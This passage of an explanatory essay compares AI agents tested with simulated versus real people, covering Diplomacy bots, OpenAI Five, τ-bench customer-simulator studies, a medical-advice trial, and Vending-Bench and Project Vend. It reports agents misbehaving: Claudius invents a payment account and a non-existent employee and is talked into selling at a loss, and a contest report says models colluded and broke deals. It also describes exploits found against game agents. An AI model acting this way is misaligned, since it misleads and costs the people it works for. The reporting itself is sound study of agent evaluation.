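The ± figures are standard errors. DORA came 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games, a mediocre result for a program that beats top players one against one. Diplodocus finished ahead and DORA last of the four, both in the simulated population and against people. But Diplodocus's lead over BRBot shrank from at least 10 points in simulation to 3 or 4 against people, and the smaller lead could be due to chance.

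The two versions of Diplodocus owe their results to a modified goal in self-play. Instead of maximising its expected score u, each simulated player maximises

u − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the player's strategy, τ is a strategy learned by imitating people, and D (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far π departs from τ. The larger λ is, the more closely a player keeps to human habits rather than pursuing points. During training the players draw different values of λ, so Diplodocus practises with players that behave roughly like people of varying skill. In real games it expects the other players to follow human habits but uses a small λ for its own moves.

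Merely starting from human data is less effective. An agent that began by imitating people and then trained by ordinary self-play drifted away from human play and scored only 15 per cent among the programs.

### CICERO: negotiation with strangers

Players also negotiate in ordinary Diplomacy, where the problem of conventions is plainest, because two agents that invented a language together would have no reason to invent English. Meta's CICERO, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues introduced in 2022, therefore learned from people from the start. The team had records of 125,261 online games, including 40,408 with dialogue, which contained nearly 13 million messages.

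CICERO combines a language model with a planner. The planner uses the board and the conversation to predict what each player will do, with the same penalty for straying from human behaviour. It then picks a move for CICERO and a plausible, useful move for the player it is talking to. The language model writes a message consistent with those moves, and filters discard nonsense and messages that would give away too much. If the other player's answer changes the prediction, the planner revises the moves.

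Between August and October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an online league against opponents who were not told it was a program. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents, and it finished in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game. No message during the games suggested that anybody had recognised it as a program, though one player later voiced a suspicion about one of its accounts.

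This is good evidence that an agent can learn human conventions from recordings and then use them with strangers. But the league's conditions made the test easier. Each negotiation lasted five minutes, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped to hide CICERO's mistakes. Players also couldn't see each other's usernames during a game, so someone CICERO had broken a promise to would have had trouble holding it against CICERO the next week. CICERO's planner modelled only how messages affected the current turn's moves, not how they might affect a relationship over the whole game. A league in which players built up reputations would have tested that weakness.

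### What strangers did to OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Teammates can share everything they know, so a team run by one program is in effect a single player, which makes the game more like chess than Diplomacy. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned the game over ten months. It trained against its latest version in 80 per cent of games and against older versions in the rest. The researchers limited play to 17 of the game's 117 characters and excluded a few items. On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none.

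After the match against OG, Irpan (2019) wrote on his blog that he fully expected somebody to find a simple trick that OpenAI Five handled badly. OpenAI then opened the program to the public for four days in an event called Arena, and his prediction proved partly right. OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of its 7,257 competitive games, but 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it, 42 times in total. According to ONE Esports, one team won ten games in a row by split-pushing each time, which means that players spread out and attack along several paths instead of meeting the enemy in one big fight. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that two teams had apparently worked out how to win.

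If the game is balanced, the zero-sum guarantee means that an equilibrium strategy loses no more than half the time to anyone, so its chance of losing ten games in a row, as OpenAI Five did, is at most 1 in 1,024. OpenAI Five was evidently far from equilibrium against this tactic, even though it had beaten the champions.

The headline figure hides this for two reasons. Teams played 2.3 games each on average, so most of them had little time to learn anything. Berner and colleagues also counted abandoned games as wins, and these made up 3,140 of the 7,215. Among the games that people finished, the record was 4,075 to 42, or 99.0 per cent. (People mostly abandoned games that they were losing, so the correction shouldn't be pushed very far.)

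Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, to imitate recorded human games (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). They then entered it in a league of programs, some of which trained solely to find weaknesses in the main agents. In 2019 the finished agents played people from anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official online service, and ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated players.

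Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions don't directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against opponents who played it repeatedly. A player who meets an anonymous opponent once has no reason to look for its particular weaknesses and little chance to exploit them. Both trials were against people, but AlphaStar's measured ordinary strength, while Arena also let a determined team return with a plan.

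DeepMind had trouble keeping the AlphaStar trial blind, a problem no replica would have produced. Scientific American reports that after 50 games, some players noticed three accounts with exactly the same number of games over a similar period. In the replays they saw actions that would be extremely difficult for a human, and DeepMind had to take steps to disguise its agents.

An offline attacker can sometimes find an agent's weaknesses better than live human players can. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat a frozen copy of DORA at two-player Diplomacy. It won 86 to 91 per cent of games, depending on DORA's settings, whereas top players had scored only about a fifth of the points after as much practice as they wanted. Self-play had left a large weakness in a superhuman agent. For a purely competitive game, then, much of what self-play lacks is an opponent, human or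 not, that targets the agent's weaknesses.

### Can human data or varied partners replace live people?

Developers can reasonably reply that they don't need live people during training if they have enough recordings of people or enough variety among the simulated partners. Diplodocus and CICERO strongly support using recordings. Human data can also be valuable in competitive games, for a different reason. In a simplified StarCraft experiment, Vinyals and colleagues found that without human data AlphaStar's rating fell from 1,540 to 149, below the 418 of the game's easiest built-in opponent. The recordings exposed the agent to strategies it would hardly ever have found by itself.

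An imitator is useful only to the extent that it resembles the people the agent later plays with. In two of the five Overcooked kitchens, the imitator predicted people poorly and the agent that trained with it gained less. Carroll and colleagues also built a planning program that used the imitator to predict its partner's actions. The planner got stuck in loops when it worked with the other imitator, which behaved slightly differently. Neither imitator learned from its partner during a game, whereas people do. The language models that now play customers in tests of service agents are far more flexible, but researchers still have to ask how closely they resemble real people.

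The alternative is to train with many different partners and hope that human behaviour falls somewhere among them. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, which deliberately produces agents with different conventions and trains a final agent to work with them all. In a test with 25 people in one Overcooked kitchen, the CoMeDi agent was the only one of four to exceed 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner. The result is encouraging but narrow, with a p-value of 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

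Training with varied partners helps an agent only if they differ in the ways its later partners will. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose training partners had various ways of making onion soup. When it was paired with a partner who wanted to make tomato soup, the agent kept adding onions and produced worthless mixtures. All its training partners had pursued the highest score, so it had never worked with one that simply preferred tomatoes. The paper recommends adding partners with such preferences, which is sensible, but someone still has to anticipate which preferences to include.

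Another approach is to let the agent adjust to its partner during play. *CooT* (2025) trains an Overcooked agent to do this. In its human study, each participant plays with seven agents in each of three kitchens.

A language model trained on human writing can share a language with people without reliably acting on their conventions. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had models play short repeated games with each other and with people. GPT-4 did well in games that rewarded self-interest. It did badly in a game where two players want to meet but prefer different places, and where the obvious solution is to take turns. It coordinated better with people when asked to predict the other player's choice before making its own. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well do better.

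Before testing an agent with people, developers can train it twice and have the two versions play together, as Bakhtin and colleagues did with DORA. If the versions fail to cooperate, their conventions are arbitrary and people are unlikely to share them. Developers learn much less if the versions cooperate, as two copies of the onion-soup agent presumably would, because both may have picked up the same habit from the same method or training data.

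## Customer service and medical advice: simulated people compared with real ones

In Overcooked, the self-play agents did better with real partners than with an imitation of them. Customer service agents, by contrast, usually succeed more often with simulated customers than with real ones. Simulated customers are cheap, though. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, put the cost at between 0.6 and 18 US cents per conversation, depending on the model.

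### A τ-bench task, step by step

τ-bench (the Greek letter tau, for "tool-agent-user") is a widely used set of 165 customer service tasks that Yao and colleagues released in 2024. Of these, 115 take place in an online shop and 50 at an airline.

Each task begins with a private instruction for the customer. In one, the customer has received a mechanical keyboard and a smart thermostat. He wants to exchange the keyboard for one with clicky switches and the thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no keyboard that is clicky, backlit and full-size, he wants to exchange only the thermostat. The task also comes with a database and a set of policies that the agent must follow.

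A language model reads the instruction and plays the customer. The agent can't see the instruction, so it has to find out what the customer wants by talking to him. The agent can also call tools, small programs that do things such as look up an order or record an exchange.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. If the customer was supposed to learn something, such as the size of a refund, the program also searches the agent's messages for that text. The agent gets a reward of 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise. So if the shop had no suitable keyboard and the agent persuaded the customer to take a quiet one, the agent would score 0 even if the customer was pleased.

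τ-bench therefore combines a sandbox, which is the shop's or airline's database and tools, with a simulated participant, the customer.

### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 US residents online to play the customer, gave them the same private instructions and collected three conversations for each of the 165 tasks. They also had 31 language models play the customer. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout, so this paired test varied only the customer.

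The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most favourable ones. Developers had trained four of the 31 models specifically to play users or sound human, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor grasp of complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

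The human figure comes from fairly conscientious participants. A GPT-5 judge scored how well each person had played the role and answered the survey, and the researchers kept only the sessions that passed. One researcher labelled 51 sessions by hand and found that the judge had rejected 6 of the 40 good ones. Unfiltered participants would probably have given the agent more trouble, which would widen the gap.

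The simulated customers also wrote differently. GPT-4o is a typical case:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| contain three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant typed only a name and a ZIP code, and later said he wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered the same question in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It then confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message. The person needed eight turns, compared with three for GPT-4o.

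Zhou and colleagues also found that people used more accusatory language than simulated customers, who often apologised and suggested something else. This evidence is weaker because the software counted certain words in all of the customer's messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

### An index of similarity

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined these measurements into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, such as the share of polite messages, they take the simulator's value M and the human value H and compute

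similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

A measure scores 100 when its value is the same for simulated and real people. GPT-4o scores about 48 for politeness and about 7 for its share of short messages. Averaging such scores gives four components: communication style (D1), how the customer gives information (D2), clarification (D3) and reactions to errors (D4).

Another component measures whether the agent succeeds at the same rate with simulated customers as with people. For this Zhou and colleagues adapted the calibration error that Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had used in an earlier study of τ-bench. Researchers sort the tasks into M levels of difficulty and compute

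ECE = Σ wᵢ |sᵢ(human) − sᵢ(simulated)|, summed over levels i = 1 to M

Here sᵢ is the agent's success rate at level i with each kind of customer, and wᵢ is the share of the data at that level. An ECE of zero means the rates agree at every level. Because the formula ignores the sign of each difference, an ECE of 0.15 could mean that the simulator overstates the agent's success rate, understates it, or overstates it at some levels and understates it at others.

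The last component, Eval, measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match those that people gave. The index is the plain average:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

People score 92.7 when the researchers compare separate groups of participants. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0 and does worst on communication style, at 45.1. More capable models aren't reliably better at playing customers. GPT-4o-mini scores 72.1, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4 scores 59.2.

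A single index can mislead someone who needs only one of these measures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a calibration error of 0.081, the same as when separate groups of people are compared with each other, so by that measure it predicts the agent's success about as well as a new group of participants would. But it writes so unlike a person that its index is only 60.3, lower than that of most other simulators. The calibration error is more useful to a developer who wants a success rate, while the behavioural scores better show how an agent copes with curt, vague messages.

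Zhou and colleagues tried prompting a simulator, GPT-5-mini, to behave more like a person on 50 tasks. The prompt told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent seen in real people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the human figure of 6 per cent, and emotional messages became rarer instead of more common. The calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29 and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. These results suggest that a simulator's habits are hard to adjust one at a time, but they come from one prompt on one small model and don't rule out that a better prompt would work.

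### The automatic check and the customer's opinion

After each conversation, participants reported whether the agent had completed the task, and their answers often disagreed with τ-bench's reward. They judged the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those that scored 1. Reward and judgment were weakly associated (a Cramér's V of 0.168, where 1 is a perfect association).

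Zhou and colleagues argue that the reward misses much of what people care about, which is clearly true of things like efficiency and tone. But the customer isn't always the better judge of whether the task succeeded. Someone who can't see the database may not notice that the agent exchanged the wrong lamp. A customer may also leave without a refund because the policy forbids one, and the agent, having correctly refused, usually gets a reward of 1. Later audits that Zhou and colleagues cite also reported errors in some of τ-bench's tasks and answers. These errors affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between people and simulators, since both worked on the same tasks.

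Simulated customers can also fill in the survey, but they tend to rate the agent higher than people do. On a three-point question about whether the agent seemed human, GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher than people's. The interface showed human participants the agent's intermediate steps, which some found wordy, and this may have lowered their ratings somewhat. GPT-5.1 also reported more willingness to use the agent again, but was slightly less likely than people to say that the agent had completed the task.

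### Which people a simulated customer resembles

Seshadri and colleagues first changed only the model that played the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks, the success rate ranged from 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. They ran each model only three times, and results varied by about 3 points between runs, so the exact spread is uncertain. Jain and Sandhu later found a larger spread with a newer agent, GPT-5.5, whose average reward on 375 tasks from τ-bench's successors ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which of seven models played the customer. This spread is about as large as the gap between people and the most favourable simulators in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Two laboratories that test the same agent with different simulated customers could therefore publish quite different scores.

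Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age bands. Those in the other countries were aged 18 to 34. Each participant attempted four of 18 shop tasks. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each possible success rate: 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent.

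| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated success rate on these tasks is 50.0 per cent by construction, which was almost exactly right for the first group and more than 10 points too high for the second. The difference between the two American groups remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1 against 33.4 per cent, though that age band included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

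The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong product variant, more often for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.0 per cent of conversations, against 25.2). The study shows that a single simulated customer can give a fair average for one group but miss a serious problem for another. It can't establish that dialect itself caused the difference, because the two American groups also differed in race, and people reported their own dialect.

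When the researchers gave the simulated customer a nationality by adding a typical first name and a city, the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and hardly changed for Nigerians.

### Do simulators understate success on the hardest tasks?

On the tasks where the agent had failed all five times with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with American participants. On the tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with the American participants. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make agents look worse than they are on the hardest tasks and better than they are on moderately difficult ones.

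The averages agree in direction with Zhou and colleagues, who found that simulated customers mostly make agents look better. American participants lowered the success rate from 50.0 to 45.2 per cent. The findings conflict only on the hardest tasks, and some of that conflict may be a statistical artefact called regression to the mean.

Suppose an agent completes a task with a simulated customer 20 per cent of the time in the long run. The chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, and the researchers would then label the task 0 per cent. If they ran the same simulator again, they should expect some successes. So even if people behaved exactly like the simulator, the agent would seem to do better with people on tasks labelled 0 per cent and worse on tasks labelled 100 per cent.

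This may explain some of the 30.8 per cent, depending on how many of the 115 tasks have a low but non-zero success rate. It doesn't explain the result at the 60 per cent level, where the rate fell to 39.0 per cent with real people. The average across all the shop tasks was about 68 per cent, so a second round of simulations on those three tasks should, if anything, have produced a higher rate. That finding therefore looks more solid, although it is based on so few tasks.

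The same noise affects the study's experiments with prompts. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. The researchers take this as a sign of sensitivity to the prompt. But if they repeated the five runs with the old prompt, a task with a true success rate of 50 per cent would move about three times in four, and even one with a true rate of 90 per cent would move slightly more than half the time.

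The solution is to sort the tasks using one set of runs and make the comparison using another. Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging each task's difficulty over all the simulators, so luck had much less effect.

Tests with simulated customers may still underestimate agents on some hard tasks, because the simulated customer can cause the failure. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones, and blamed the simulated customer alone for 40.0 per cent of the simulated failures. If GPT-4o, playing the customer, misreads an instruction the same way every time, the agent will fail all five runs, while people who read the instruction correctly will get a better result.

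### Why agents do worse with people

Zhou and colleagues think simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode" by volunteering information, cooperating after errors and never getting properly annoyed. Their data show that these habits occur together with higher success rates, but not that the habits cause them.

Jain and Sandhu have evidence against part of this explanation. In their tests, the most common fault of simulated customers was giving information before the agent asked for it. One opened a conversation with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and his phone number. The agent's success rate was about 4 points lower, on average, in conversations with this fault, though the direction varied between models and types of task. The researchers didn't assign the fault at random, so it might have been more common on harder tasks, but it is still unlikely to explain a 14-point advantage. Among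 successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer had volunteered information.

A more mundane explanation is that people don't follow instructions as exactly as language models do. Seshadri and colleagues read failed conversations and found that the customer alone was at fault in 62.2 per cent of those with people and 40.0 per cent of those with simulated customers. The agent alone was at fault in 24.5 and 48.9 per cent respectively.

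If the instruction tells a participant to ask for the red suitcase and she asks for the blue one, τ-bench will record a failure even if the agent does everything right. A real customer who asks for the blue suitcase presumably wants it. Some of the failures with human participants therefore come from giving them a script, and the agent might do better than 63.6 per cent with real customers.

Paid role-players, however, have no money at stake and no missing parcel. They have the relevant details in front of them, whereas a real customer may have forgotten which email address she used, or may be lying about the state of the goods. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that playing a customer differs from having a genuine need. Both studies replaced a language model with a person but left the shop, the orders and the consequences simulated. They show that this replacement changes the result, but they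 don't establish what the success rate would be in a working shop.

### Medical advice: an Oxford trial

Misunderstandings do more harm in medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

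Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions they had in mind. One group could consult GPT-4o, another Llama 3 and a third Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
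|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients consulting the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People consulting the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The models did well by themselves but gave their users no measurable benefit. The control group chose the right action about as often as people who used a model, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

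People often left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of the conversations, compared with more than 90 per cent when they had the full scenario. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description. Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

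Even more was lost after the model had given the right answer. Participants named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent of all their suggestions were correct. Users therefore had to choose between them, and did little better than chance.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with simulated patients, following the method of earlier medical benchmarks. GPT-4o played every patient. In its prompt, the researchers gave it the full scenario and told it that it had no medical knowledge, should use plain words and short messages, and must not invent symptoms. In each conversation, it chatted with one of the three models until it had answered both questions. The researchers ran ten conversations for each combination of scenario and model, 300 in all.

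The simulated patients did much better than people. A constant error would be easy to correct for, but their results also failed to show which scenarios people would find difficult. When the simulated patients' success at choosing an action was 10 points higher in one scenario than in another, people's success was only 2 to 3 points higher, with wide margins of error. The two groups' success at naming conditions was unrelated. A developer who used these patients to find the dangerous cases before release would have focused on the wrong scenarios.

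Part of the reason must be that a prompt can't remove GPT-4o's medical knowledge. A patient who knows why a sudden headache matters is more likely to mention that it was sudden. The simulated patients were also runs of one model, and they were too alike to represent ten different people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

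The trial took place in 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer ones may well ask better questions that elicit the symptoms users leave out. It is less clear that they would prevent the larger loss, which occurred after the model had named the right condition. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but leave open whether users would benefit.

The participants were not ill either. The researchers used written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, so nobody was frightened or in pain. Participants could only reread the text to find out where it hurt, whereas a real patient can press her stomach. A real patient may also describe her symptoms less clearly than the three doctors did in the scenarios. It is hard to guess which of these effects is larger, so the trial's percentages shouldn't be read as rates for real patients.

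### Building and testing better simulated users

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, started from 351 sessions in which people, instead of role-playing, worked with agents on things they wanted for themselves, such as web apps, games and designs. For their own simulators, a program extracts each person's goal, requirements, style and reasons for stopping from the session. A language model then uses this profile to play that person with a different agent. Because the new agent will do different things, the original session can't supply the right reply at each turn. The simulator should instead preserve what the person wanted and how they judged the work.

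Simulated users can behave oddly even when they have a detailed profile. One asked two agents for a complete package for a YouTube channel. The first agent delivered a logo and a banner, and the second delivered only prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". In another session, the real person had complained that a program wasn't updating, but the simulated version named the faulty line of code and explained how to fix it, doing much of the agent's job.

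Zhou, Hsu and colleagues scored six simulators in three ways: whether they ranked nine agents in the same order as real users' reactions did, whether they behaved like real users as a group, and whether each one stayed true to the individual it represented. The results for four of the six were:

| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Group behaviour | Individual fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
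| Profile-based, with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena's method, with GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| τ²-bench's method, with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

MIMESIS-9B is the only one of the six that its developers trained to play users, and it came last. It also had less to work with, since it received only a goal and the agent's messages, while the profile-based simulators could inspect the files that the agent produced. Together with the four specialised models that did poorly on τ-bench, this is a discouraging record for purpose-built simulators so far, though none of those four had learned from people doing τ-bench tasks. (Zhou, Sun and colleagues deliberately kept their human conversations out of training so that they could serve as a test.)

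The simulator that behaved most like real users wasn't the best at ranking agents. SimulatorArena's method had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the reference order, which for nine agents without ties means it put 6 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. The Sonnet 5 simulator's correlation was 0.44, or 10 pairs in the wrong order. With so few agents, the difference may not be reliable. The reference order also only approximates what real users thought, because it came from a language model's reading of their reactions.

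Simulators are improving partly because researchers are finding better ways to catch their faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten faults in their simulated users, such as pursuing a different goal, stopping early or favouring one agent. Three earlier sets of measures each detected only five or six of the faults, and none detected favouritism. Their combined scores rose when the simulated user accepted broken work. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had also chosen the faults, and they counted a fault as detected if any one measure fell reliably. Their measures of group behaviour missed early stopping, because the simulator usually talked for longer than people did and cutting it short made it look more human. Other 2026 projects test simulators against a scenario's requirements (ARGUS), real patterns of success and failure (CUE) or shopping behaviour (UserArena).

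Jain and Sandhu set a lower standard by testing only whether a simulated customer follows its instructions. They had a language model write several checks for each task and counted a conversation as faithful only if it passed them all. Of the conversations in which the agent succeeded, 24.4 per cent failed at least one check. In one, the simulated customer said it was turning off its phone's airplane mode but never did. Such failures change the test without showing up in the agent's score, and a simulated customer that passes every check may still be nothing like a person.

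Such faults matter more when developers use simulated customers to train agents. If the simulated customer volunteers everything and the agent is rewarded without having to ask, training will reinforce asking too few questions. The agent may then do badly with real customers who type only a few words at a time.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from each domain. They also recommend reporting whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions stayed the same. The human results can also help correct the simulated scores. The choice of people for the smaller set matters too. Seshadri and colleagues found differences between American groups, and if they had tested only White speakers of Standard American English, the simulated average would have looked almost perfect.

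## Running a shop: Vending-Bench and the real businesses that followed

In the customer service and medical studies, the agents dealt with real people whose parcels and headaches were imaginary. Andon Labs replaced more of the simulation with real things. It began with a simulated vending machine, moved to real ones in 2025, and by the summer of 2026 had language models running a shop, a café and several radio stations with real money. The simulated and real businesses differ in too many ways to count as a paired test, but the real ones produced many situations that the simulation didn't contain.

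### The simulated machine

Vending-Bench gives a language model $500 and an empty vending machine. The agent looks for products, emails suppliers, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. If it misses the fee for ten days, it goes bankrupt. Each task is easy to do once, but keeping them up for months of simulated time is hard because the record of a run soon outgrows the model's context window, and the agent has to rely on its notes.

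The original version works out demand with a formula. For each product, a language model estimates how many units would sell on an ordinary day (b), what price buyers expect (r) and how strongly sales respond to price (e, a negative number). If the agent charges p, expected sales are roughly

sales = b × [1 + e × (p − r) / r] × d

where d combines adjustments for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer. The program then adds some random noise. Suppose a cola has b = 6, r = $2 and e = −2. At $2.50 the price is 25 per cent above what buyers expect, so sales fall by half to three cans a day. An agent can learn a market like this by trying a few prices. Buyers in the formula never haggle, and they never ask for anything that isn't in the machine.

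PYMNTS reports in *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with a net worth of $2,217.93 and o3-mini with $906.86, while a person who ran the same simulated business reached $844.05. In one run, however, Claude mistakenly believed its orders had already arrived. After ten days without sales, it concluded that the business had failed and decided to close it, which the simulation did not allow. When it continued to be charged a $2 fee, it tried to report the charge to the FBI's cybercrime division.

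Andon Labs later released Vending-Bench 2, which runs for a simulated year and scores the agent only on its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed. Inc. reported that Gemini 3 Pro ended its year with about $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,017. The highest score TechFeed reported in July 2026 was $11,181.87, for Claude Opus 5. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives the same figure for a contest between several agents, but TechFeed gives Opus 5 about $7,000 in that contest, so Vending Times probably mixed up the two tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may have beaten the $11,181.87 score.

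Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the second version, nearly six times the $11,182 result, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Unlike that estimate, the $844 in the first version was one person's actual result.

### A real fridge in an office

In spring 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let Andon Labs set up a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it for about a month, and Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

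The shop was only partly live. Claudius's email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler. But the customers were real employees who could message Claudius on Slack, and they immediately tried to make it misbehave. It refused to sell dangerous items but gave in to requests for discounts. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others followed, Claudius bought a batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. When somebody pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius agreed to abolish its 25 per cent employee discount, but it was offering discounts again within days.

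Claudius also missed easy profits, and the shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Six cans cost about $15 online, but Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free.

Petersson told PYMNTS that simulation and reality differed mainly because human customers could talk to the agent. That fits the discounts and the cubes, but Claudius also told customers to send money to a payment account it had made up, which nobody had tricked it into doing. At the end of March it invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee called Sarah, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. These episodes look much like the simulated call to the FBI. The simulation had already exposed one of the main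 problems, that an agent can lose track of what is true during a long run, but not how easily customers could talk it into losing money.

### Procedures worked better than a boss

Anthropic's second report, *Project Vend* (2025), came out in December. By then Claudius had moved to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. It could see what it had paid for each item, check prices with a web browser, keep records on customers and collect payment before placing an order. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

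Anthropic says that making Claudius follow set procedures was among the most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its new instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before replying. Customers got higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were realistic. Anthropic describes this as rediscovering that "bureaucracy matters", because checklists help workers avoid mistakes that others have already made.

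Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, with much less success. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, each of which lost the shop all the revenue from a sale. It turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Some nights the two agents stopped discussing business and exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, so it had many of the same weaknesses, whereas the rule about checking prices depended less on the model's judgment.

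It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the procedures, because the models, tools and prompts all changed during the same months, and Anthropic notes that its employees had grown tired of pressing for deals. A simulation could settle this fairly cheaply by running the shop a hundred times with the procedures and a hundred times without them. It would first need customers who ask for unusual products, because the procedures don't apply when everyone buys what is already in stock.

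### Onions and the minimum wage

Two incidents from the second phase show what a simulated shop lacks in institutional depth.

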